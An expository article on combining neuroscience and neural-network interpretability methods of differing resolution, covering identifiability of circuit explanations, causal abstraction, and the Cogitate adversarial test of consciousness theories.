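# Combining interpretability methods of different resolution to decide between rival explanations

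## What triangulation means and what the methods measure

Triangulation means testing one claim with several methods that are likely to err in different ways. Researchers who study brains or artificial neural networks use it when two explanations of how a system does something both fit everything a single method has found. The methods differ in how small a part and how short an interval they can distinguish, and in whether they only observe the system or also change it, so one method can sometimes settle a question that another leaves open.

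When people who have been blind from birth read Braille, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which maps changes in blood oxygen, shows activity in their visual cortex. The visual cortex may have taken over part of the work of reading, or areas for touch and language may do all of it, and the visual cortex may become active only because it is connected to them. Both the reading and the scan would look the same in either case.

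The review *Transcranial brain stimulation* describes an experiment that distinguished between the two explanations. The experimenters used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that disrupts activity in the cortex beneath it. Pulses over the visual areas disrupted Braille reading in the blind volunteers but had no effect on sighted volunteers reading embossed Roman letters by touch, so the click of the coil or a general disturbance of touch is unlikely to explain the disruption. The result favours the first explanation, but only in the modest form that the visual cortex contributes something to Braille reading. It does not establish whether the visual cortex handles the shapes of the letters, their spelling or some later step.

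Rival explanations, as used here, are accounts of the same behaviour that name different internal mechanisms and cannot all be true. For example, "the visual cortex helps" is compatible with "the touch areas help" but not with "the touch and language areas do everything". A more precise instrument does not always decide between rivals. The N400 is a wave in the brain's electrical activity roughly 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is larger when the word fits its context badly. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, report that some researchers link it to how predictable the word was and others to the difficulty of fitting its meaning into the sentence. The field still has no agreed account, even though the wave's timing is measured very precisely.

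### Where the idea comes from

The word "triangulation" comes from surveying. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, date the practice to at least the 1600s, when surveyors used the geometry of triangles to calculate hard-to-measure distances from ones they could measure easily. Critics have complained that the scientific use of the word is unrelated to surveying. Lawlor and colleagues reply that both involve estimating an unobtainable quantity from several positions. The likeness is fairly loose, though, because a surveyor's measurements combine by a known formula, whereas a scan and a magnetic pulse yield different kinds of quantity, and someone has to argue for what each implies about the claim.

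Psychologists came to a similar idea through a dispute about definitions. The physicist Percy Bridgman's doctrine of operationism ties a concept's meaning to the operations used to measure it, and many mid-twentieth-century psychologists thought a single operation was enough. *Operationism again* recounts Grace's (2001) argument that they had misread Bridgman, and that psychologists corrected the mistake in the 1950s as they began to require several measures of any variable they could not observe directly. Grace emphasises a 1956 article by Garner, Hake and Eriksen, who called this strategy "converging operations". In *Converging operations revisited*, Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990) applied it to infants, who cannot report what they see, and described its goal as narrowing down the alternative explanations of a behaviour.

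The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the idea its general form. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he described using several means of determination to "triangulate" on a common phenomenon. He traced the practice back to Aristotle and thought science had used it for centuries without examining it much. *Mathematical Robustness* (Corfield, 2008) quotes a definition from another of Wimsatt's papers, which says that a thing is robust if people can detect, measure, derive or produce it in a variety of independent ways. Corfield's example is Jupiter's moons, whose robustness was in doubt when Galileo invited leading astronomers to look through his telescope.

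Wimsatt's robustness differs slightly from the psychologists' converging operations because it primarily concerns whether something exists. A second kind of scanner could confirm that the visual cortex is active in blind readers, which would make the activity more robust but wouldn't favor either explanation. Deciding between rival explanations requires adding a method for which they predict different results.

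Lawlor and colleagues, writing about research on the causes of disease, set out the most explicit rules for triangulation. At least two approaches must address the same causal question, and their main sources of bias must be unrelated. The researcher has to name those biases, give their expected direction where possible, and allow for differences in the timing and duration of what each approach examines. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions, because agreement is then hard to explain as error. They do not count running several statistical methods on one dataset as triangulation, because the analyses share the same measurement error and unmeasured causes and may therefore agree on a biased answer. By the same reasoning, three different classifiers trained on the same activations from the same prompts are only a sensitivity check. *A guide for planning triangulation studies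 to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers should mostly choose a complementary set of approaches in advance rather than collect whatever already exists.

### What the brain methods measure

Spatial resolution is the smallest part of a system that a method can tell apart, and temporal resolution is the shortest interval or step it can tell apart. The table gives approximate values for the main brain methods, most of them from Zhang and colleagues. The values for electrodes inside the skull come from Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, and those for TMS come from the 2009 review *Transcranial magnetic stimulation, synaptic plasticity and network oscillations*.

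| Method | What it measures | Spatial resolution | Temporal resolution | Coverage | Observes or intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity | A few millimetres | Seconds | Whole brain | Observes |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electric fields at the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Broad, but weak for deep structures | Observes |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head | Millimetres to centimetres | Milliseconds | Mostly cortex in the folds | Observes |
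| Intracranial EEG | Voltage from local populations of neurons | 3–5 mm for large contacts, 50–200 µm for small ones | Under a millisecond | Sparse; patients only | Observes; the contacts can also stimulate |
| Single-neuron recording | Spikes of individual cells | One neuron | Under a millisecond | Very few cells | Observes |
| Lesions | Abilities lost after damage | Depends on the injury | None within a task; the damage lasts | Wherever the damage falls | Intervenes |
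| TMS | Change in behaviour after a pulse | About 1 cm | One precisely timed pulse | About 2 cm below the scalp | Intervenes |

The figures leave out some important differences. The fMRI signal peaks 6 to 8 seconds after the neurons fire, so it can't separately time a process that takes a tenth of a second. EEG and MEG record timing well but can't pinpoint location on their own, because different arrangements of active cortex can produce the same pattern at the scalp. Stockart and colleagues call this the inverse problem. Researchers must therefore add assumptions to turn an EEG recording into a map, and two different maps may fit the recording equally well. Electrodes in the brain largely avoid this problem, and their signal is ten to a hundred times cleaner than scalp EEG. But surgeons place them where they suspect epilepsy, so they may not cover the areas needed to test a theory.

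Stockart and colleagues also warn against concluding much from the absence of a signal. Recordings inside animals' brains have shown clear prefrontal activity in tasks that did not require the animals to report what they saw. fMRI and scalp EEG had not readily found such activity in tasks of this kind. These coarser methods can miss an effect that is brief or involves few neurons.

Recording alone also cannot show whether activity has any effect. *Only time will tell* notes that this applies to the timing of activity as well as its location. An area may become active early or late without contributing to the task, so disturbing the area is a stronger test. Lesions are the oldest such test, and *Methods matter* explains the standard inference from them. If damage to one area impairs ability A but spares ability B, the result is a dissociation. If damage to a different area does the reverse,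 the two results form a double dissociation, which makes it unlikely that A was impaired simply because it is the harder task. Natural lesions are imprecise, however. According to *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, modern scans of the brains that Paul Broca described in the nineteenth century, a founding case for the localisation of speech, showed damage that was larger and closer to the midline than he had reported.

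TMS is reversible, and the experimenter chooses the site and the moment. A pulse over the primary visual cortex some 60 milliseconds or more after an image is briefly flashed, around when the cortex processes it, can leave the viewer unable to see the image. The spatial figure in the table can vary with the coil. *Figure-Eight Coils for Magnetic Stimulation* reports a map of the motor cortex with points 5 mm apart, made with a coil whose shape focuses the pulse. Ordinary coils cannot reach deep structures such as the hippocampus.

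### The parts of a transformer

Most research on mechanisms inside artificial networks now concerns the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer that handles text divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the vector at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

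$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(a_k + m_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what that layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. Since this is a sum, a researcher can separate the contribution of each part.

Attention heads move information between positions. For positions $t$ and $s$, a head computes a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$ and a key $k_s = W_K h_s$, and the weight that $t$ gives to $s$ grows with the product $q_t \cdot k_s$. The head then uses these weights to mix information from the positions it attends to, and copies the mixture into position $t$. The MLP works on one position at a time and computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and each output of $\sigma$ is the activation of one MLP neuron.

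Evidence about a network can concern its weights, its activations, or a circuit. The weights are the numbers in the matrices $W$, which are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers that the network's parts produce on a given input, so they vary with the input. A circuit is a subset of parts and connections proposed to carry out a behaviour.

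### What the network methods measure

"Spatial" and "temporal" are analogies here. Space refers to the parts of the model, from a whole layer down to a single weight. Time can refer to at least three things: the order of the layers, the token positions, or the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A method may show fine detail in one of these and none in another.

| Method | What it measures | Spatial resolution | Temporal resolution | Coverage | Observes or intervenes |
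|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether a classifier can read a variable from activations | Usually a layer's whole vector | Layer, token, checkpoint | Variables that the researcher has labelled | Observes |
| Sparse features | Directions in activation space that are active on few inputs | One direction | Layer and token | Whatever the auxiliary network captures | Observes, until someone alters a feature |
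| Ablation | What the model loses without a part | Layer, head, neuron or feature | Layer; token if the researcher chooses | The parts and inputs tested | Intervenes |
| Activation patching | Change in output when an activation from another input replaces the original | Layer, head, neuron or feature | Layer and token | The pairs of inputs tested | Intervenes |
| Circuit discovery | Which parts and connections carry a behaviour | Heads and MLPs, or features, with their links | Layer; sometimes token | One task, or one input | Usually intervenes or estimates the effect of doing so |
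| Weight analysis | What the learned parameters can compute | Down to one weight | Layer and checkpoint | Not tied to particular inputs | Observes |

Some of these methods closely resemble methods in the first table. A probe is like a decoder trained on brain scans, and it has the same weakness as the Braille scan, because a layer may contain information that the rest of the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as correlational until an intervention supports it. Ablation is like a reversible lesion. Activation patching has no good equivalent in people, because nobody can copy the state of a brain area during one sentence into the same brain during another. Weight analysis only distantly resembles tracing the connections between neurons.

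### Complete records and their limits

Anyone who holds a network's weights can store every activation on a given input. They can also run the same input again, change one number and leave everything before it as it was. With the random choices fixed and the same arithmetic on the same hardware, any difference in the output comes from that change. No brain experiment offers this. The Braille study had to compare different people, and two presentations of the same word never find a brain in quite the same state. (Outsiders cannot do it with a commercial model whose weights the company keeps private, but that is a restriction on access.)

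So the limits in a network come from other sources, including the choice of unit. Many single neurons respond to several concepts that seem unrelated, so researchers look for directions that run across many neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction can work without capturing everything about how a model represents a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms. Even with a complete record, researchers still have to choose which units to describe it in, and several explanations can fit it.

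Some methods are also limited because they only approximate the model. A sparse autoencoder, the usual auxiliary network for finding sparse features, imperfectly reconstructs the activations from a small number of directions, and some of the features it finds may play no causal part in the model's behaviour. Several methods for tracing the circuit behind a single output go further and replace the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute, so the circuit they find describes the substitute first. How well it also describes the original depends on faithfulness, which is how closely the substitute reproduces the original's behaviour or computation.

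The computation needed also grows quickly when parts act together, because researchers then have to test combinations. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* observes that lesion research has mainly disturbed one element at a time. Combinations can be tested in a network, but even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and those 144 heads have $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Researchers can test only a tiny fraction of these, so they use shortcuts to search. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of one token, and according to Barez and colleagues, the computation behind a behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to summarise.

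## Why one kind of evidence leaves several explanations standing

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. They thought most researchers assumed that explanations were identifiable, and listed papers that use the phrase "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one.

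Méloux and colleagues define a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm and a place in the network for each of its steps. In the circuit-first strategy, which they also call "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own and then work out what its neurons compute. In the algorithm-first strategy, or "what-then-where", researchers write down a candidate algorithm and then search the network for activations that behave like its intermediate steps.

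### A network small enough to search completely

Méloux and colleagues tested whether either strategy leads to a single answer by using networks so small that they could try nearly every candidate. Their main example was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to compute "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", then combine the results with an AND gate.

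For the circuit-first strategy, the researchers tested every combination of neurons and connections with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then tried to read each neuron in each circuit as a logic gate. A reading was consistent if the neuron's activations separated into a range for 0 and a range for 1, in a way that followed from the readings of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total for a network with six hidden neurons.

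A second XOR network helps explain why the number is so large. A neuron in such a small network takes only a few values, and the boundary between 0 and 1 can go in more than one of the gaps between them. In one circuit, a boundary at 0.151 makes a certain neuron an "implies" gate, while a boundary at 0.397 makes it a "not" gate, and both fit the rest of the circuit. Some gates also differ only on a combination of inputs that never reaches the neuron, so the data can't distinguish between them.

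When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are too low because the search in this experiment covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Méloux and colleagues also extended part of the search to a larger network. They trained one with 784 inputs to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and searched only its last few layers, which were very narrow. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output of those layers. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

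Networks trained on logic gates are much simpler than language models. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so networks that learn more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

### Swapping internal states

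The algorithm-first strategy uses a stricter test, which comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Suppose that an algorithm $A$ has an internal variable $Z$, and that a researcher thinks a group of neurons $V$ in the network $N$ carries it. The researcher takes two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$, and patches the activations of $V$ from the run on $s$ into the run on $b$. The network should then give the output that the algorithm gives after the same swap:

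$$N_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = A_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) \quad \text{for all } b \text{ and } s.$$

Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two give the same output after matching swaps of internal values between inputs, both for each of the algorithm's variables and for several variables swapped together. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs match.

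In the XOR algorithm above, let $Q$ be the variable "not both inputs are 1". On the base input (1, 1), at least one input is 1 but $Q$ is 0, so the output is 0. On the source input (1, 0), $Q$ is 1. If the researcher copies the values of the supposed $Q$ neurons from the source run into the base run, the output should change from 0 to 1 under this algorithm. If it stays at 0, those neurons don't carry $Q$.

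This test is much harder to pass than one of whether the circuit gives the right answers, because the algorithm has to predict outputs that the network would never produce undisturbed. It still did not single out one explanation. In the main XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 placements. In the second network, they tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four passed. As the networks grew, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

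*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. To establish that, researchers have to assign each variable its own separate group of neurons or other low-level parts. Méloux and colleagues searched for such groups, but more than one assignment passed.

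### When any algorithm fits

To test for a variable that runs across many neurons, researchers often transform a layer's activations before they make the swap. They apply an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, exchange some of the resulting coordinates, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the network continues from

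$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big([\phi(h_s)]_Z,\ [\phi(h_b)]_{\text{rest}}\big),$$

where $Z$ marks the coordinates that supposedly carry the variable. Most researchers restrict $\phi$ to linear functions, usually rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without the restriction the test is empty. Under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is an alignment map that makes the algorithm pass perfectly:

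1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

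The theorem covers swaps that use values arising from actual inputs, as researchers' swaps normally do. Roughly, it works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct state in every layer, so a sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can depend on exactly which inputs went into the swap. Every output is also reachable from every layer, so $\phi^{-1}$ can return a state that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. They concede that the second and third assumptions can fail. For example, a language model's final layer may be too narrow for some words in the vocabulary ever to be the top prediction.

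A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone would find it in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some maps. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model reads a sentence such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to" and should continue with "Ann". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They looked for this algorithm in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, it aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. Such models can't do the task and fail the fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

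The results also cast doubt on findings about which layers contain a variable. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps aligned well in the early layers and much worse in the third, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. The linear maps alone might suggest that the relevant variables are only in the early layers.

Two results are reasons not to give up on the test. The nonlinear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but badly on sentences with names absent from their training data, which were a better check. The linear maps' scores also tracked the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy over training much more closely than the nonlinear maps' scores did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe in linear representations here, but admit they can't formally justify that belief. They advise using linear maps where there is independent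 reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older philosophical argument that almost any physical system implements any computation if we are free enough in how we describe it. Philosophers had presumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would block this argument. Swapping internal states imposes such a requirement, and the theorem gives a version of the argument that still holds under it.

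Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that they can imitate the variable the researcher is looking for by linking causally unrelated features. In one of its tasks, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A strict map carries the opposite risk of missing a variable that the network holds in a nonlinear form. A high score therefore supports an algorithm only if the researcher is right about how the network encodes information, which the score doesn't measure.

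### Real rivals and restatements

The large counts overstate the problem because some of the explanations are the same one in different words. The four formulas that passed in the second XOR network form two pairs. In the first pair, one formula requires "not both" and "at least one", and the other checks whether "both" or "neither" holds and negates the answer. These are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, and Méloux and colleagues' listing places their parts in the same neurons, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas are related in the same way. That leaves two algorithms, which seem to differ because one has an extra step in the second hidden layer.

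Relabelling can't account for the rest of the counts, since many of the explanations use different neurons. Gates that differ only on a combination of inputs that never occurs are also real rivals, because someone could force that combination on the neuron and observe the result.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every possible network that implements one also implements the other. The two interpretations in each De Morgan pair are equivalent by this standard, since exchanging labels turns one into the other.

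Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing two models, even when nobody knows what algorithm either of them uses. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how well a linear function can turn the internal representations of one model into those of another. In each of $n$ rounds they make two comparisons, one starting from each model, and count how often a model is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model. With $c$ as the total count, the score is

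$$1 - \left|\frac{c}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the models share an algorithm, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so $c/n$ and the score are both about 1. If every model is closer to its own variant, $c/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

The score was first tested on transformers whose algorithms were known. The test used six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely related the two algorithms were. On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between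 them, which agrees with earlier reports that the two families use different circuits for the task.

The method has an identifiability problem because Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to decide which parts were unimportant when they made the variants for GPT-2 and Pythia. If several circuits can account for a behaviour, that choice is uncertain. The comparison also assumes that a linear function is the right way to match representations. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess at the reason.

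Equivalence also depends on the level of description. All networks with the same behaviour are equivalent if an interpretation records only inputs and outputs, but no two different networks are equivalent if it records every weight. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as two incompatible explanations, whereas under Sun and Toneva's criterion it can be one interpretation with two implementations. A researcher who wants to know how the model solves the task might reasonably ignore the difference in location, but one who wants to edit the model needs to know which neurons to change.

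Some conflicts between explanations come only from the wording. Two circuits can each be sufficient for a behaviour, but they can't both be "the circuit for the behaviour". A test of sufficiency doesn't support that second claim for either circuit.

### What researchers claim and what they show

Two audits examined how often published work goes beyond its evidence in this way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports one mechanism rather than another. Two such assumptions for activation patching are that the patched parts include all the causal pathways and that the patch does not activate a normally dormant one. They picked ten papers from four lines of research, and a single coder found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of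 them, although six discussed some. Five papers used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so partially.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again they found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a measure for the missing assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled. These figures are rather weak because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where nobody would expect a section on assumptions. They also agreed little on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and do not present their counts as estimates for the whole field.

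Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them. They used Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has rungs for association, intervention and counterfactuals. In their example, a probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations supports only the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about the effect of the change on the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim is that the model would have refused one particular prompt if its activations had been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations, so a claim also requires identifiability.

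One study examined 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 it could score, 53.5% used wording that could imply a higher level of causal evidence than the method provided (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these gaps were a single level, typically where a paper described an intervention with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit".

This audit has limits, partly because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations. Seven models, including Claude, then repeated the classification with moderate agreement (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for the size of the gap). These models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same errors. Joshi and colleagues checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. They coded "may encode" as "encodes", and counted "encodes" as a top-rung claim even though many researchers use it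 to mean only "is decodable from". When they stopped counting gaps that rested only on such conventions, the figure fell to 47.0%. They warn against citing the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable, because it concerns what a reader might infer from the wording.

### Whether a unique explanation is necessary

Méloux and colleagues consider the objection that it matters little if several explanations fit the same evidence. On this view, if an explanation is meant to predict or control a model, several may serve equally well, and there is no need to choose. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which differ in their underlying entities but give identical predictions.

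The reply is convincing when the surviving explanations have the same implications for everything the user plans to do. Joshi and colleagues suggest how much a researcher needs to know for each kind of use. Knowing the representation up to a linear transformation and a shift is enough to classify inputs from a model's activations. Knowing the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, without separating them, may be enough to steer a model. To edit a single piece of knowledge, a researcher needs to isolate the individual element.

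Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. Their argument allows several explanations to survive, as long as those explanations agree about new conditions as well as the tested ones.

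Different tests of a circuit may disagree when a model has redundant circuits. Suppose that either of two circuits can produce a harmful behaviour. A researcher who has found one of them can use it to predict the behaviour, and perhaps to trigger it, but deleting it may not stop the behaviour, because the other circuit can still produce it.

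## Finding predictions on which the rivals disagree

Two explanations can fit every result so far and still imply different outcomes for an experiment that nobody has run. To find such an experiment, researchers work out what each explanation implies for a particular part of the system at a particular moment, then look for a place and time where the implications differ and an available method could detect the difference. They also need to write down beforehand which results would count against each explanation, because a determined supporter can usually reconcile the explanation with a result afterwards.

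The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories that study consciousness, looked for predictions on which two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience disagree. It organised an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and how to interpret its results before anyone collects the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

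According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts information about it across a network that links the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with parietal and higher sensory areas. A sudden burst of activity called ignition starts the broadcast. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself as a whole, in ways its separate parts could not. A quantity called phi measures this capacity. IIT's proponents think the network with the most phi probably lies mainly in the posterior cortex, towards the back of the brain.

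### From a theory to a place and a time

Neither theory's central idea is easy to test directly. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) note critics' objection that nobody can currently compute IIT's phi for a system as complex as the human brain. IIT's proponents link phi to the posterior cortex by further arguing that the dense, grid-like connections there should produce a lot of it. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) call this location an auxiliary prediction in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, which sets out the consortium's plan.

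GNWT is more definite about anatomy, but part of its network lies in parietal and sensory areas that IIT's proponents also favour. A signal there would fit both theories, so the consortium concentrated on the prefrontal cortex, where their predictions differ most.

The experiment tested predictions about the content of an experience, which brain areas act together, and how the brain maintains an experience over time. For content, IIT predicts that a classifier can best decode what a person is seeing from the posterior cortex, and that adding prefrontal activity should not improve the decoding. GNWT predicts that the information should also be present in the prefrontal cortex.

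The maintenance prediction shows how a broad theory can be tested precisely. Suppose a picture stays on a screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. Under IIT, posterior activity should last as long as the picture. Under GNWT, prefrontal activity should rise 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears, die down, and rise again 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after it disappears. Between these two rises, temporary changes in the connections between neurons should hold the information. The table shows whether each theory requires activity in its own part of the brain during each of the three periods that the researchers compared.

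| Picture lasts | 0.8–1.0 s after it appears | 1.3–1.5 s | 1.8–2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | GNWT | Neither | Neither |
| 1.0 s | IIT | GNWT | Neither |
| 1.5 s | IIT | IIT | GNWT |

fMRI is too slow to separate these periods, so this test depended on MEG and intracranial EEG.

The theories' predictions differ, but both could turn out true or both false. If posterior activity lasted as long as the picture and prefrontal activity rose twice, both theories would pass. The Braille experiment was more decisive because disrupted reading supported one explanation and contradicted the other.

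Melloni and colleagues decided in advance how to interpret each possible result. Some negative results would count as failures, and others would be less conclusive because a limitation of the method might explain them. The consortium preregistered the final criteria. The prediction about content would pass if a classifier could distinguish at least one pair of categories and the orientation of at least one category. The consortium treated this prediction as non-critical for IIT, because that theory concerns what a network does for itself rather than what an outside observer can read from it. On maintenance, the results would challenge IIT if posterior activity did not last, and GNWT if the prefrontal bursts were missing. Ferrante and colleagues describe their approach as lenient, because success on any one feature was enough to avoid a failure.

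### One task, three methods

All 256 participants did the same task, 120 of them in an fMRI scanner, 102 with MEG, and 34, all epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside their skulls. They saw faces, objects, letters and false fonts (invented letter-like symbols), one at a time. Each category had 20 examples, which could face forwards, left or right. In each block, participants looked for two targets, either a particular face and a particular object or a particular letter and a particular false font. When they were looking for a face and an object, the letters and false fonts were irrelevant, and vice versa. The orientation and duration of the images never mattered to the task.

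This let the researchers train a classifier on faces and objects from blocks where those categories were irrelevant to the task and test it on blocks where they were relevant. Such a classifier can succeed only if it picks up a signal that doesn't depend on the task.

All the pictures were easy to see, so supporters of a theory could not blame a missing signal on a faint stimulus. But because participants were conscious of every picture, the experiment can't distinguish activity that makes people conscious of a picture from activity that merely follows the picture, so a design like this is better at refuting a theory than at confirming one. Ferrante and colleagues accept this limitation because they wanted to know whether the mechanisms that each theory requires appear when people are plainly conscious.

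Theory-neutral teams collected and analysed the data, in at least two laboratories for each method. For fMRI and MEG, they tuned their analyses on a third of the usable recordings (35 people for fMRI and 32 for MEG), then preregistered them and ran them on the remaining 73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG. This kept them from adjusting an analysis to suit the final data. They did not split the intracranial recordings, which are rare, so those results lack this protection. The three methods used different participants, as Liu, Ferrante and colleagues (2026) explain in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. Researchers can therefore compare what the methods found in a brain area, but they can't compare the methods within one person.

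### What a classifier could read

The table gives the approximate accuracy for faces and objects, which produced the clearest results.

| What the classifier read | Area | Intracranial EEG | MEG | fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object (chance is 50%) | Posterior | Over 95% | Above chance | 75% |
| | Prefrontal | 70% | Above chance | 60%, in a few regions |
| Which way a face was turned (chance is 33%) | Posterior | 95% | 75% | 45% |
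| | Prefrontal | Not detected | 35% | Not detected |

These percentages aren't comparable between methods. For example, the intracranial classifiers combined electrodes from 29 patients as if they belonged to one brain, and the high figures for orientation come from averages over groups of trials. The useful comparison is between posterior and prefrontal cortex within one method.

All three methods showed that the posterior and prefrontal cortex both carried information about category. Intracranial EEG and MEG also showed that this information lasted only briefly in the prefrontal cortex but persisted in the posterior cortex for about as long as the picture was displayed.

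The theories' predictions differed more sharply for orientation. The intracranial recordings favoured the absence of orientation information in the prefrontal cortex, with Bayes factors between 5 and 9, meaning the data were 5 to 9 times more probable if the information was absent than if it was present. With fMRI, 34% to 55% of the prefrontal voxels (the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain) supported absence, 1% to 9% supported presence, and the rest were inconclusive.

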